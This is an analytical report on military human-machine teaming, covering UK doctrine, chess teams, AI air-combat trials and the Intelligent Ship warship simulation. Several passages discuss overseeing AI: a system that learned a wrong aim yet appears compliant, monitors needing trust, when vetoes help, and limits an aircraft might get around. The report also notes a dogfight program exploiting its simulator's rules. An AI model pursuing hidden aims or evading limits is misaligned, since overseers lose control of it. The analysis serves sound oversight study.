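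The warning conflicts with DCDC's own remedy for too much data. In its headquarters of the future, software agents would filter, combine and classify every flow of information, and commanders would see only the useful part. Some filtering is unavoidable, since nobody can read 40 laptops' worth of data. But the more a headquarters needs the filter, the less its staff can tell whether the filter has determined their decision. One way to test this would be to give several teams the same problem with different filters and see whether their decisions vary with the filter.

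### Oversight of goals in paragraph 3.13

DCDC insisted on human oversight even when machines on both sides make rapid tactical decisions. In paragraph 3.13 it wanted people to watch for "emergent effects" (results of machine interaction that nobody designed) that depart from the goals of the machines' "human managers, in that moment". People should also intervene when events go beyond what the machines can handle.

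JCN 1/18 comes closest to discussing goal divergence in its example of unexpected interactions, the "Flash Crash" of May 2010. In DCDC's rather simplified account, one trader's deceptive orders drove automated trading systems into a loop and temporarily took trillions of dollars off American share prices in under 36 minutes, a result no bank wanted. DCDC was right to expect that armies of fast machines could produce something similar.

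The problem is how people would carry out the oversight. In its discussion of the Flash Crash, DCDC wrote that automated systems can decide much faster than people can monitor or restrain them without help from machines. If so, the person in paragraph 3.13 needs a second machine to do the monitoring, and the Ministry needs evidence that this machine is trustworthy. DCDC did not discuss what that evidence would be.

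The wording also covers only effects that arise between machines. A single aircraft that has learned the wrong aim in training could pursue it without interacting with any other system. Its behaviour might also match what its managers want "in that moment". The river aircraft that learned to report tractors would show no fault until a tractor appeared. A more capable system could do what its operators want for much longer while working towards a different aim.

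People are also supposed to step in when a situation exceeds the machine's abilities, which assumes that they can handle it better. As machines improve, such cases will become less common, but people will still need to watch for unintended aims.

### Between narrow and general AI

Under an expiry clause in the preface, the note's assumptions lapse as artificial general intelligence approaches. The clause was unusually candid for a planning document, and sensible, because steps three to five depend on machines having particular weaknesses. But DCDC did not say how to recognise that general AI was approaching, or name anyone to decide when the approach had begun.

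Its definitions also leave a large gap between narrow and general AI, where the general-purpose AI models of 2026 fall. These models can write software, summarise reports and interpret images from plain-language instructions without being modified for each task, but they cannot match the human brain at everything it can do. Some of the limits that DCDC listed in 2018 have held up better than others.

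| Machine weakness in JCN 1/18 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Poor with unstructured data such as images and sound | Mostly out of date. DCDC already noted that machines were overtaking people at recognising images |
| Tend to fail on problems unlike their training data | Much less true of problems in text and software. Failures still occur and are hard to predict |
| Lose old skills when trained on new tasks | Less important, because one model can hold many skills and switch between them |
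| Vulnerable to inputs altered to deceive them | Still true |
| Poor at fine handling of objects, such as ropes and doors | Still largely true of robots outside controlled settings |
| Poor at nuanced judgement in ambiguous situations | Disputed, and hard to test in conditions resembling war |

DCDC named predicting human behaviour as something computers did badly, but the Ministry of Defence's later *Developing Command and Control* (2025) includes a proposal for AI agents that would assess other groups' intentions and how they might respond in a crisis. The stated reason is that human assessments are subjective and limited by what people can take in. The proposal draws on Dstl research, which suggests that such software could plausibly exist but does not show that it predicts better than an experienced analyst.

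The gap matters most for a system that is better than its operators at much of a job, can plan several steps ahead and use other software, and still makes errors they would not expect. Such a system is too capable for the 2018 division of work but not capable enough to trigger the preface's expiry clause. DCDC offered one reassurance, that in the era of narrow AI all machines would act because a person had set them a task. That is probably still true of most systems, but setting a machine a task does not give a person control over every aim it pursues while doing it.

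### What followed the note

In 2022 the British Army set out how it would use robotics and autonomous systems to add combat power, act faster and reduce risk to soldiers. It aimed to equip a light brigade by 2025 and to spread the machines widely across its division by 2035. The Army's glossary cites JCN 1/18 as the source of its entry on human-machine teams, but DCDC's own lexicon had no entry for the term. The Army adapted its definition from a sentence in the note's statement of purpose, so it describes what the note is about without saying what a team is.

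The Army described three kinds of team, which it expected to follow one another as technology improved:

| Team | What the soldiers do | Expected burden on them |
|---|---|---|
| Enhanced | Control machines as tools | Significant |
| Integrated | Give machines tasks, and cede more control as trust and technology grow | Reduced |
| Supervised | Supervise machines that outperform people | Minimal |

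The supervised team goes beyond DCDC's argument in JCN 1/18 that people belong in the team because they do some things better than machines. In a supervised team the machine performs better, and people are there to keep what the Army calls meaningful human control. That is a legitimate legal and moral reason to include them, but it makes the supervisor's job harder than it appears in the Army's chart. Given Bainbridge's point about supervising faster machines, a minimal burden may mean that the supervisor is no longer checking very much.

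The Army's account of trust improved on the four factors. It wanted trust "optimised rather than simply maximised", because soldiers who trust machines too much depend on systems they may not understand, while those who trust them too little underuse capable machines. It also wanted regulators to trust soldiers, and society to trust regulators. Commanders would remain wholly accountable, and every system would keep a "safety catch", which is valuable but still requires somebody to know when to use it. The Army asked for AI that is explainable, secure and demonstrably trustworthy, but did not specify what evidence would demonstrate trustworthiness.

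The UK Ministry of Defence's tender notice *Human Machine Teaming (HMT)* (2022) proposed a three-year, £300m framework through which the Army could buy and try machines in quantity. It had four parts: hardware, software, technical services, and networks. The Ministry wanted enough evidence from trials to decide what was worth buying in larger numbers. It put human factors in the technical services part, alongside safety, design and ethics, so firms could bid to supply robots without bidding for any of the work on how soldiers would use them. The notice describes what the Ministry intended, not what the Army bought or learned.

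DCDC returned to the subject in five information notes on command and control, published between February and May 2024. On the web page for the series, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Command and control in the future* (2024), DCDC promised a full concept note late that year, but the Ministry did not publish it until 8 September 2025, as Joint Capability Concept Note 1/25, *Developing Command and Control*. By then DCDC had become Defence Futures, which the Ministry has since restructured again, and the note came out under the authority of the Director of the Integrated Warfare Centre.

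JCN 1/18 still has some standing. The Ministry of Defence lists it among the documents underpinning the 2025 note, and its web page carries no withdrawal notice, whereas the Ministry has withdrawn *Future of Command and Control*, a concept note published the year before JCN 1/18. Researchers also still use its central claim. In *Give us a hand, mate!*, a review of research on teaming, Patel, Boardman and colleagues repeat it almost word for word, although they mention AI and leave out robotics.

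DCDC's 2018 note looked seventeen years ahead, to 2035. The UK Ministry of Defence's 2025 note stops at about 2030 because changes in technology and the operating environment will probably invalidate key assumptions made today. This limit is more useful than the 2018 one because it is clear when it has been reached, though it does not help if the assumptions fail sooner.

The Ministry also proposes that machines do some of the checking. Software would follow a headquarters' discussions, record the reasons for decisions, point out inconsistencies in the staff's reasoning and flag relevant law and policy. This could catch mistakes, particularly when staff are tired at night. It could also make staff less willing to overrule the software, and the note does not propose a way to measure that effect. A person is to keep "overall control and accountability", which would allow almost any division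 of work beneath that person. The Ministry lists cost, energy use, technical failure and enemy deception among the limitations of AI, but does not address the concern in paragraph 3.13 that machines might depart from their managers' goals without enemy interference.

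## Chess and air combat: what people add to a stronger machine

The central claim of JCN 1/18, that a team of people and machines beats either alone, rests largely on one chess tournament. Chess is a good test of the claim because games have exact results and players kept repeating the experiment as computers improved.

### The amateurs who won in 2005

Garry Kasparov was world chess champion when he lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. He also promoted games in which people and computers played as partners, hoping for the highest level of chess ever played, as he wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010). In June 2005 the website Playchess ran a "freestyle" tournament that allowed any kind of help and offered a first prize of $10,000. Several grandmasters entered with computers. Two versions of Hydra, a purpose-built chess machine, also entered, but both went out before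 the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). With four entrants left, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that the strongest chess player on the planet was a grandmaster with a computer.

Four days later two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton, who coached school football, and Zackary Stephen, who managed databases, won the tournament. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their American ratings as 1685 and 1398, ordinary for club players, and puts some of their opponents about 1,000 points higher. Under the usual rating formula, a player 1,000 points behind should score roughly three points in 1,000 games.

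The pair explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They ran several chess programs (engines) on three ordinary PCs. For each move they picked about three candidates, from their own experience or from what the engines agreed on, and divided the analysis between them. When one of them found something strong, they compared the engines' evaluations. They had learned how each engine evaluated particular kinds of position. They also tried to spot what the engines missed because of the "horizon effect", in which an engine overlooks whatever comes just after the last move it calculates.

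Their opponent in the final was Vladimir Dobrov, a Russian grandmaster working with another strong player. The first two games were draws. In the third, nearly every engine recommended the same pawn move, but the team rejected it for a queen move that would force Dobrov to move his own queen before he could advance in the centre. They won that game and drew the fourth, winning the match 2½ to 1½. Much of their advantage came from preparation. Stephen had tried out the opening in hundreds of games between engines, and they gained time on the clock while Dobrov worked out his replies.

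Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process had beaten a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, a strong player with a machine and a worse process. The UK Ministry of Defence quotes this conclusion in full. It is plausible, but the evidence is thin. One decisive game settled the final, and Cramton and Stephen had nearly lost an earlier match when a position became too complex to analyse in the time available. Nobody entered the same three PCs without them, so the tournament can't show how much they added. It is better evidence that skill with a chess program differs from skill at chess, which is useful to anyone choosing operators for military systems.

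### What happened as the engines improved

A team using Hydra won the second freestyle tournament, as ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* reports. In the sixth, in 2007, a 32-processor machine called Mission Control played with no human help. It finished first of 112 entrants in the qualifying stage, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007), but only sixth of ten in the final. Nickel (2007), in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, names the winners as Vasik Rajlich and his wife Iweta, an international master. Vasik Rajlich had written Rybka, one of the best engines of the time. Human help therefore probably still helped in 2007, although one of the winners knew in detail how the software worked, as few military operators will.

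Correspondence chess gives a more recent test. The Spectator Australia explains that players may use engines freely and can think about a move for days or weeks, so they have ample opportunity to improve on the machine. Before strong engines, the best players won by wide margins. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* notes that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with twelve more wins than losses. In the 32nd final, which the American Jon Edwards won in 2022, only the last-placed player won or lost more than two games, according to the forum discussion *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*. Another discussion, *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (2023), counted 55 draws in the next final while it was still in progress. One contributor thought there might be a single decisive game, lost by someone who miscopied the engine's move.

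Edwards (2023) believes he did contribute. In *Human champion of computer chess*, he says the skill now lies in giving up favourite openings for ones that lead to fixed pawn structures, where a player can manoeuvre for a long time, even if the engine scores the position as exactly level. In one game of the final he spent 38 moves forcing an opponent to push a pawn one square, a plan he says no computer would consider or find. *32nd World Correspondence Champion is an American* quotes him as saying he never found a win in that game.

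So many draws make the human contribution hard to measure, because if neither side makes a serious mistake, the result is the same whether or not the human had a good idea. But a contribution that hardly ever changes the result can't be large. In a podcast debate, the U.S. Army War College's *AI* (2023), the American defence analyst Paul Scharre says that people now add no value in chess and just get in the way. Scharre had used human-machine chess teams as a model for military ones, so he had no obvious motive for playing down their success.

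In 2018 DCDC quoted an opinion that Kasparov had already changed. He said in 2017 that machines would inevitably outstrip "even human-plus-machine" at nearly any discrete task, as O'Neill (2017) reports in *We don't need to lose out to machines, says the man who did*. The DCDC chapter that quotes his older view also has a footnote on AlphaZero, a program that had reached the highest level of chess after four hours of playing against itself. By 2020 Kasparov was comparing people to shepherds who nudge a flock of algorithms one way or another, according to ChessBase's *Garry Kasparov* (2020).

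He also thought that machines would dominate only closed systems such as games. War has no fixed rules and no one has complete information, so people could well remain useful in it long after they stopped being useful in chess. This is a reasonable argument for military human-machine teams, but it is an equally good reason not to use the 2005 chess tournament as evidence for them.

### A hundred experiments outside chess

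*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) draws on much more varied evidence. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, on tasks from classifying images to writing. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper compares each combination with whichever partner did better alone, which is the comparison DCDC's claim requires.

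On average, the combination did worse than the better partner alone. The difference was −0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07) in Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations and corrects for small samples. If results follow a normal distribution, this modest gap places the typical combination at about the 41st percentile of results from the better partner alone. The combinations did beat people working alone, so adding AI to human work helped far more reliably than the reverse.

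The average conceals a pattern. Combinations lost ground on tasks that involved choosing between options, and did significantly better on tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images. The partners' relative strength mattered too:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

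People gained from the AI's help when they were better than it at the task, but they made the results worse when the AI was better. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when a machine has got it wrong. Clark (2024) concludes in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* that "poor performers make poor supervisors".

Defenders of teaming can fairly object that in most of these experiments the AI made a suggestion and a person took the final decision. Very few gave each partner a separate part of the job, which is what DCDC recommended, so the review provides little evidence about a well-designed division of work. But it is directly relevant to an officer who approves or rejects a machine's choice of target, because that is also a decision task in which a person makes the final decision.

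The experiments also predate most of the AI systems now in use. If the pattern holds, more tasks will move from the first row to the second as AI improves. Newer systems might also be better at flagging their own doubtful answers, which would make human checks more useful. Experiments from before mid-2023 can't show which effect is larger.

### Air combat from ALPHA to live missiles

The UK Ministry of Defence also mentions AI "that consistently beats Top Gun instructors" in air combat. The system was ALPHA, which the American company Psibernetix developed with US Air Force researchers. It used fuzzy logic, meaning rules that work with degrees such as "fairly close", and a genetic algorithm that repeatedly recombined the most successful versions of those rules. ALPHA became famous after Gene Lee, a retired US Air Force colonel and instructor, flew against it in a simulator in October 2015.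 He later reported that he could not shoot it down and that it beat him in every long engagement. The ministry's phrase somewhat overstates this result.

Later trials moved from simulators to real aircraft, and the human role changed each time.

| Trial | What the AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| ALPHA, 2015, simulator | Controlled fighters armed with missiles | Fought against it |
| AlphaDogfight, 2020, simulator | Flew an F-16 in close gun duels | Trained the competing programs; one F-16 pilot fought the winner |
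| X-62A, 2022–23, modified F-16 | Flew the aircraft, including dogfights against a crewed F-16 | Sat in the cockpit ready to take over; revised the software between flights |
| Gripen E, 2025, Swedish fighter | Flew long-range engagements and told the pilot when to fire | Monitored from the cockpit |
| MQ-28 Ghost Bat, 2025, Australian uncrewed jet | Flew into position and fired a missile at a target drone | Supplied tracking data and authorised the shot from two other aircraft |

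DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, ran the AlphaDogfight trials, in which eight teams competed. The winning program, from a small company, Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force pilot by five simulated duels to none. The contest was narrow, however. The pilots had only guns, and the programs knew exactly where their opponent was, which real sensors never guarantee. Heron's program also favoured head-on gun attacks, which pilots avoid in training because of the risk of collision. Near-collisions had no consequences in the simulator, so these attacks made sense under the contest's rules, but a commander would have had good reason not to want them in real flight.

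The X-62A flights dealt with this problem. DARPA and the US Air Force had to make the software obey safety limits and training rules, and engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of code over 21 flights. In September 2023 the aircraft flew nose to nose with a crewed F-16, closing to within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles an hour. DARPA said that the safety pilots never had to take over in the dogfights, but it did not say who won them. The flights are good evidence that an AI can fight within limits that people set, but they do not show that it fights better than a pilot.

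The German company Helsing supplied the AI for the Gripen flights and named it Centaur. The software managed the engagement and prompted the pilot to shoot, although the name suggests a person directing a powerful machine. People were more clearly in charge in the Ghost Bat trial, because the crew of a radar aircraft had to authorise the missile launch. But the target was a drone that did not fight back, so the trial tested the connections between the aircraft more than human judgement.

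In all five cases, people served as opponents or safety pilots, supplied data, or held the authority to fire. None of these trials compared a machine alone with the same machine and a human partner. They show machines becoming capable of the flying and much of the fighting, but not whether adding a person to the team would improve the result.

### Overseeing a machine that plays better

Strong machines sometimes make choices that experts cannot assess at the time. Kasparov noticed that AlphaGo, which beat a leading player of the board game Go, made strong moves that a top human would never consider. Scharre says that people sometimes understand a chess engine's move only later in the game, when its effect on the position becomes clear. Someone overseeing such a machine may therefore be unable to tell a brilliant move from a blunder when it is made.

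The more often a machine is right, the harder it is for a human veto to improve its results. Suppose a machine chooses correctly 90 times in 100 and its overseer can block any choice. If blocking a wrong choice helps as much as blocking a right one harms, vetoes improve the results only when the overseer blocks wrong choices at more than nine times the rate of right ones. For a machine that is right 99 times in 100, the rate must be more than 99 times as high. An overseer who can't tell right choices from wrong ones blocks both at the same rate, which worsens the results of any machine that is right more than half the time.

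The required ratio falls when a wrong shot does more harm than a missed opportunity. If it does 50 times as much harm, the ratio for the first machine drops from nine to about 0.2, and even random vetoes would help. But in that case nobody should let the machine choose its shots at all. Vetoes are most useful between these extremes, when the overseer has some ability to spot errors and errors do more harm than delays.

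Suppose a fighter pilot directs an uncrewed aircraft whose software regularly beats her in the simulator. Two hostile fighters approach. At 40 miles the uncrewed aircraft turns away from the nearer one, dives and switches off its radar. It may be drawing that fighter away from its partner until the fighter runs short of fuel, or a faulty sensor may have reported a missile that does not exist. Both possibilities look the same on her display, and she will not know which is true for at least a minute.

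The pilot cannot judge each of the aircraft's actions. If she orders it back into the fight, she may ruin a winning manoeuvre. If she lets it continue because it is usually right, she has not checked its decision. More information would help only if it distinguished between the two explanations, as a second sensor showing no missile in the air might.

Before take-off, her commander set an operating area, a minimum height, a fuel reserve and a maximum of two missiles, and banned shots into an airliner corridor. These limits work whether the dive is brilliant or mistaken, because checking a position against a line on a map takes no tactical skill. They are most reliable when separate equipment enforces them, so that an error in the tactical software cannot disable them. They would also restrain an aircraft that had learned the wrong aim, provided it could not get around them.

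Some limits are weaker than they look. "Fire only at hostile fighters" relies on the machine's own identification, which failed when the Patriot battery shot down the Tornado. Commanders can't write limits against dangers that nobody has imagined. Tight limits will also sometimes rule out the winning move, though commanders can at least weigh that drawback in advance.

The pilot can order the aircraft home at any moment, but she does not know when she should. If she does so whenever a manoeuvre puzzles her, she is again overruling the machine without knowing whether it is wrong. She can instead recall it when it leaves its area, its link fails, or its reported position disagrees with her own radar, since none of these signs requires her to judge its tactics. The stop command then enforces the aircraft's limits. Stopping must also be safe. The pilots in the X-62A could end a practice dogfight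 and fly home, but an aircraft that breaks off with a real missile behind it may not survive. Nor can a stop command undo a shot the aircraft has already taken.

**Reviewing results.** That evening analysts find that the nearer fighter followed the dive, ran low on fuel and left. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a bad decision can still turn out well. The analysts could learn more by simulating the engagement 1,000 times with and without the dive, within the limits of the simulator's accuracy. They could also check the recordings for the false missile warning. Their review can determine whether the aircraft flies the next day and under what limits.

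If the overseer cannot judge the machine's moves, limits set beforehand work best. Stopping the machine still works where the decision rests on simple signs, and review still works if there are enough cases to learn from. Most of the useful human work therefore comes before and after the fight, much as Edwards contributed largely by choosing the opening. Watching the fight as it happens, which is what most people picture when they hear of a human in the loop, may be the least useful form of control.

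### Who directs whom

*Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (Sparrow and Henschke, 2023) argues that in much of warfare, people will carry out machine decisions that they cannot usefully judge. Scharre had called military teams "centaurs" because a human head directs a stronger body. The paper proposes the minotaur, which has a bull's head on a man's body, because the machine would direct the people.

They argue that software has progressed faster at thinking tasks than robots have at moving through mud or handling awkward objects, so an army can replace the people who choose targets more easily than those who load the guns. Fitts's list, by contrast, left judgement to people. Software already directs people in some civilian work. In Amazon's warehouses, algorithms decide what to collect and from where, and people fetch it. Lorry drivers increasingly follow routes that software assigns, while sensors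 monitor their driving.

Sparrow and Henschke expect machines to come to direct soldiers by advising them. Studies of automation bias show that people tend to defer to a system that has usually been right. The US Army has been developing a headset that displays tactical data in a soldier's view, and has asked industry about adding AI to detect targets and help with planning. A soldier who acts against a reliable threat warning puts the whole squad at risk, so soldiers gradually come to treat the warning as an order, although nobody has put the machine in command. Faster fighting and competition with enemies who accept machine direction add to the pressure to obey.

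The American C-RAM is a radar-controlled gun that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. A person must authorise each engagement, to protect friendly aircraft, and Scharre treats this arrangement as a model centaur. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that it is really a minotaur, because the operator is unlikely to contradict the machine. Records of operators' decisions could largely settle this. If operators sometimes refuse and are usually right to, they are adding judgement. If they almost never refuse, either the machine almost never errs or the authorisation is a formality, and only tests with deliberate errors would show which.

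Sparrow and Henschke are uneasy about their own conclusion. They suggest that a machine cannot respect soldiers as people, and that letting it send them to their deaths seems to place machines above humans. But they concede that human commanders also use soldiers for larger purposes, and that minotaur teams may win battles and save lives. They also admit that the contrast between minotaurs and centaurs is overdrawn. A squad that follows an AI's directions is a minotaur, but the army around it may still be a centaur if human officers direct the AI.

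One reply to them is that people understand context better than machines, which the UK Ministry of Defence expects to remain true for a long time, as in its example of soldiers storming a building. Sparrow and Henschke answer that the setting often makes the judgement easy, since in some battles every tank or submarine may be a legitimate target. DCDC agreed that machines would probably dominate simple areas containing only combatants. The remaining disagreement is about cluttered places such as towns. Even there, soldiers may be physically needed without making the judgement themselves, for example if a headset has already labelled the figure in the doorway as a threat.

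In the U.S. Army War College debate, Scharre's reply is about responsibility. He argues that people should keep some tasks even when machines could do them, because decisions about the use of force are the essence of the military profession. He adds that societies choose how they use a technology, and that armed forces have been slow to adopt AI, which took about 1 per cent of the US defence budget in 2023. Sparrow doubts that societies will still have that choice if an enemy gains an advantage from machine command, and he warns that human generals would lose the skills they needed to take over again. But he also insists that no country should start a war because a machine chose the moment.

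The argument from context is a forecast that better machines could prove wrong. The argument from responsibility is more durable because it doesn't depend on what machines can do, but on its own it gives the responsible person nothing useful to do. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that the law will eventually assign the blame for a machine's decision to someone further up the chain. That would be fair if the person had controlled something they could judge, such as where the machine operated, which weapons it carried, or whether to use it given its test record. It would be much less fair to blame a soldier for failing to contradict a machine that was usually right. The US Army came close to that in 2003, when its board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had not stopped the Patriot launch against the F-18.

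## Intelligent Ship: AI agents in a simulated warship command team

Most of the air combat trials paired one pilot with one AI. A warship's command team is more complicated because officers in the operations room, on the bridge and in the machinery control room share decisions about threats, course, power and repairs, and a different program could advise on each. From 2019 to 2024 Dstl ran a research programme, Intelligent Ship, entirely in simulation to explore how such a team might work. Dstl chose a warship because the decisions made aboard are complex but confined to one vessel, and it expected the results to apply to the other services.

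Dstl wanted people and AI agents to make better and faster decisions together, not to cut crews. An agent in this programme is software with one specialist job, such as planning a route, rather than a general-purpose model of the kind common in 2026. After Phase 2, Dstl replaced the term "human-machine teaming" with "human-autonomy teaming" to reflect how complex and intelligent the machines had become.

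### Three phases

DASA issued the first call for ideas in July 2019. In its *Competition document* (2019), it asked bidders to start with a clean sheet and treat AI as an equal partner of the crew. It looked ahead to the 2040s and told bidders not to let security, assurance or manual fallback constrain them at first. This was a reasonable way to get new ideas, but it postponed the question of whether the agents deserved trust.

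| Phase | Period | Money offered | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | July 2019 to November 2020 | £1m, in contracts of under £100,000 | First agents and a first version of the network linking them |
| 2 | June 2020 to March 2022 | £3m | Ten agents, joined together and tried in four events |
| 3 | 2023 to the end of 2024 at the latest | £1.7m, for one team | An air defence team designed around its people |

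Nine projects shared the Phase 1 money, according to DASA's *Revolutionary Artificial Intelligence warship contracts announced*. For Phase 2, DASA's *Competition document* (2020) reserved up to £1.5m for a company to integrate the system and allowed up to £250,000 for each agent project. The IT company CGI won the integration work and later led Phase 3. Defence Online (2021) and Shephard Media's *DASA doles out funding for Intelligent Ship Phase 2* (2021) both reported Phase 2 awards of £3m, but DASA put the figure at £2m in *£1.7 million available for Intelligent Ship* (2023). The three competitions were worth £4.7m or £5.7m in total, depending on which figure is right. Dstl paid for some parts separately, including the navigation agent.

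### The agents and the network

The fullest public account of Phase 2 is a summary that Dstl wrote for Phase 3 bidders, by Cooke and Tate (2023), in *Intelligent Ship Phase 2*. The main agents were:

| Agent | Job | Supplier |
|---|---|---|
| KNOT | Turns written naval orders into data that other agents can query, and drafts new orders | Montvieux |
| GALILEO | Breaks the mission into tasks and allocates them to agents | SeeByte |
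| AFPO | Tests plans, predicts movements and raises an alert when events depart from the mission's aim | Montvieux |
| TacNav | Plans safe routes under the international collision rules, allowing for needs such as firing arcs | CGI |
| ACE | Manages power and propulsion for quiet running, economy or availability | Rolls-Royce |
| SYCOIEA | Assesses which tracks are threats and recommends a response | CGI, HFE and DIEM Analytics |
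| IBIS | Ranks firefighting and repair tasks and estimates recovery times | Frazer-Nash |
| Red Mirror | Predicts what the enemy will do next | DIEM Analytics |
| CIAO | Settles conflicts between other agents' advice | Decision Lab |

SYCOIEA came from another Dstl programme. IBIS continued research on AI in damage control, for which Frazer-Nash, Decision Lab and Survivability Consulting had won funding in Phase 1 (Frazer-Nash, 2020).

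CGI linked the agents through the Intelligent Ship Artificial Intelligence Network (ISAIN), which the Ministry of Defence owns. When an agent needs information, it sends a request to the network, which chooses another agent to answer, passes on the request and converts the reply into a common format. Engineers can therefore replace one navigation agent with another without rewriting the rest. The network can also hold an agent's output until a person approves it. *The UK’s Intelligent Ship project*, a 2022 conference paper by Tate, Purvis and colleagues, adds that the network corrected or filled in faulty simulation data before use.

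This design is convenient for engineers, but it makes it harder for an officer to see where a recommendation came from, because an agent can use a figure without identifying which agent supplied it. CGI built a display that traced messages through the network, but the operators never had it during an evaluation because the lab's servers could not run it at the same time as the agents.

DASA had asked for people and AI to make joint decisions in which the machines were "equal not subservient", and suggested that people and agents might be interchangeable in some roles. JCN 1/18, by contrast, pairs people and machines because they are good at different things. In the trials, equality had the much narrower meaning that agents could exchange information directly, without an officer relaying it. The published accounts do not describe any agent with authority equal to an officer's.

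### How the system handled conflicting advice

Agents with different jobs often recommend different actions. SYCOIEA may recommend a heading that gives a weapon a clear line to its target, while TacNav recommends another that keeps the ship away from a tanker. Dstl calls settling such conflicts "arbitration" and wants people to be able to follow the reasons for the result.

CIAO did this in Phase 2. Decision Lab built it with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and learns from rewards for good results. CIAO compared the advice of SYCOIEA and TacNav, and a display called IRIS showed the operator the result alongside information about the mission and the ship. IRIS arrived late in the project, so the evaluations provided little evidence of how well operators could use it.

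Ranking two headings means weighing the risk of a missile hit against the risk of a collision. A captain makes that judgement based on the mission, but whoever chose CIAO's reward signals had already made part of it. Dstl's public accounts do not describe those signals. Without knowing them, an officer would struggle to tell whether a ranked list reflected the captain's view of the risks or the developer's.

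Arbitration was also rarely possible outside navigation, because Dstl had funded only one agent for most jobs and there was usually no other advice to compare. If IBIS ranked the repairs badly, no other agent would have contradicted it, and the marine engineering officer would have had to notice the mistake. Some conflicts arose because the suppliers used different conventions for time, heading and position, which the team had to reconcile during integration. For example, two agents that measured headings differently could seem to disagree about where to steer.

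Disagreement between agents can be a useful warning if their errors are independent. Suppose two navigation agents each choose a dangerous course one time in ten. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong together only one time in a hundred, and in nearly all the other cases where either is wrong, the conflict will alert somebody. If both rely on the same faulty position report, they will make the same mistake and agree with each other, so an arbitrator will have no conflict to settle. Agents on a shared network are likely to make many such shared errors because they use the same orders, tracks and corrected data.

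### One decision from damage report to helm order

Tate and colleagues list the agents and officers that took part in each type of decision, but do not reproduce the messages from a real one. The example below uses the Phase 2 agents in their actual roles, with invented events and numbers. In the example, a missile has hit the stern, a compartment beside a generator is flooding, two more missiles are approaching, and a tanker is close on the port side.

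1. SYCOIEA assesses the missiles as threats and recommends a weapon, which will have a clear line of fire only if the ship turns to port.
2. IBIS ranks the repairs against the captain's current aim. It puts the flooding first and estimates that the generator will be back in 25 minutes.
3. ACE calculates that the remaining power will not allow more than 14 knots while the weapon is in use.
4. TacNav finds that a full turn to port at 14 knots would bring the ship too close to the tanker, and recommends holding the present course.
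5. CIAO compares the two courses and ranks them, and IRIS displays the ranking.
6. The principal warfare officer, who fights the ship, consults the marine engineering officer and chooses a smaller turn that just clears the weapon's line of fire. The officer of the watch gives the helm order.

Phase 2 included only parts of this chain. Dstl demonstrated CIAO arbitrating between SYCOIEA and TacNav, but Command Lab had no simulated platform management system, the software that monitors a ship's power, cooling and other services. ACE worked with a limited substitute, and several other agents lacked information about the ship's condition that they could have used. At the end of the programme, Tate and Cooke reported in *Human Autonomy Teaming in Naval C2* that once developers were working together, they noticed opportunities such as using IBIS's predictions to limit other agents' plans.

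Dstl's main experiment compared agents that could communicate with one another and agents that could not. Without that communication, the marine engineering officer reads the 25-minute repair estimate on a screen and tells the warfare officer, who allows for it in choosing a course. This takes time, but either officer could question the estimate. If the agents can communicate, the estimate can shape the recommended course before any officer has seen it. If the repair would actually take an hour, the officers would have to spot the error in the final recommendation, where it is much harder to see.

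### The Command Lab evaluations

Command Lab is a simulated warship operations room at Dstl's Portsdown West site in Hampshire. The scenario was set in the English Channel, mainly because good data and models of it were easy to get. An enemy held the land on both sides and was blockading selected ships. A British carrier group had orders to break the blockade, and the Intelligent Ship went ahead to gather information. It planned its entry, met a submarine on the way, dealt with enemy probes, defended itself against air attack and repaired damage.

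CGI and Dstl ran three interim evaluations and a final one. After the second, they switched from whole phases of the mission to episodes of about 30 minutes, because a single fault could waste a long session. Serving naval officers who advise Dstl acted as commanding officer, air warfare officer, principal warfare officer, officer of the watch and marine engineering officer. Each kept to a role they knew and used one to three agents. Cooke and Tate describe the officers as a small group but do not say how many there were.

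The final evaluation consisted of five runs. In some the agents were separate aids, and the officers passed information between them. In the others the agents exchanged information through ISAIN. After each episode the officers completed three questionnaires:

- **Workload:** the NASA Task Load Index, a standard scale with six parts, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration.
- **Situational awareness:** a short self-rating of how well the officer understood what was going on.
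- **Trust:** 19 statements, such as "I can rely on the system" and "The system reacts unpredictably".

The team also kept message logs, screen recordings and video of the operators.

With the agents linked, the officers felt less hurried and may have found the work less mentally demanding, mostly during air defence and damage control. But they reported lower trust, and lower situational awareness while planning, in transit and during the probes. They generally talked to one another less, although this varied by episode.

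Dstl has published the direction of these changes but not the scores, effect sizes or significance levels, which may well be in the longer report that its summary condenses. Cooke and Tate call the results only "indicative", with good reason. The workload and trust questionnaires have six parts each, so with situational awareness there were at least 13 measures. If linking the agents had made no difference, 13 independent tests at the 5 per cent level would still produce at least one false positive about half the time. The measures are not really independent, which changes the exact figure, but with five runs and a handful of officers the risk is serious.

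The officers also did the linked runs first, so they had more practice by the time they used the separate agents. This could explain why their awareness was better in the later runs. Practice is less likely to explain the workload result, because it should have made the later runs feel easier, yet the officers felt more hurried in them. The lower time pressure with the linked agents is therefore the most believable finding, unless the officers were tired by the end.

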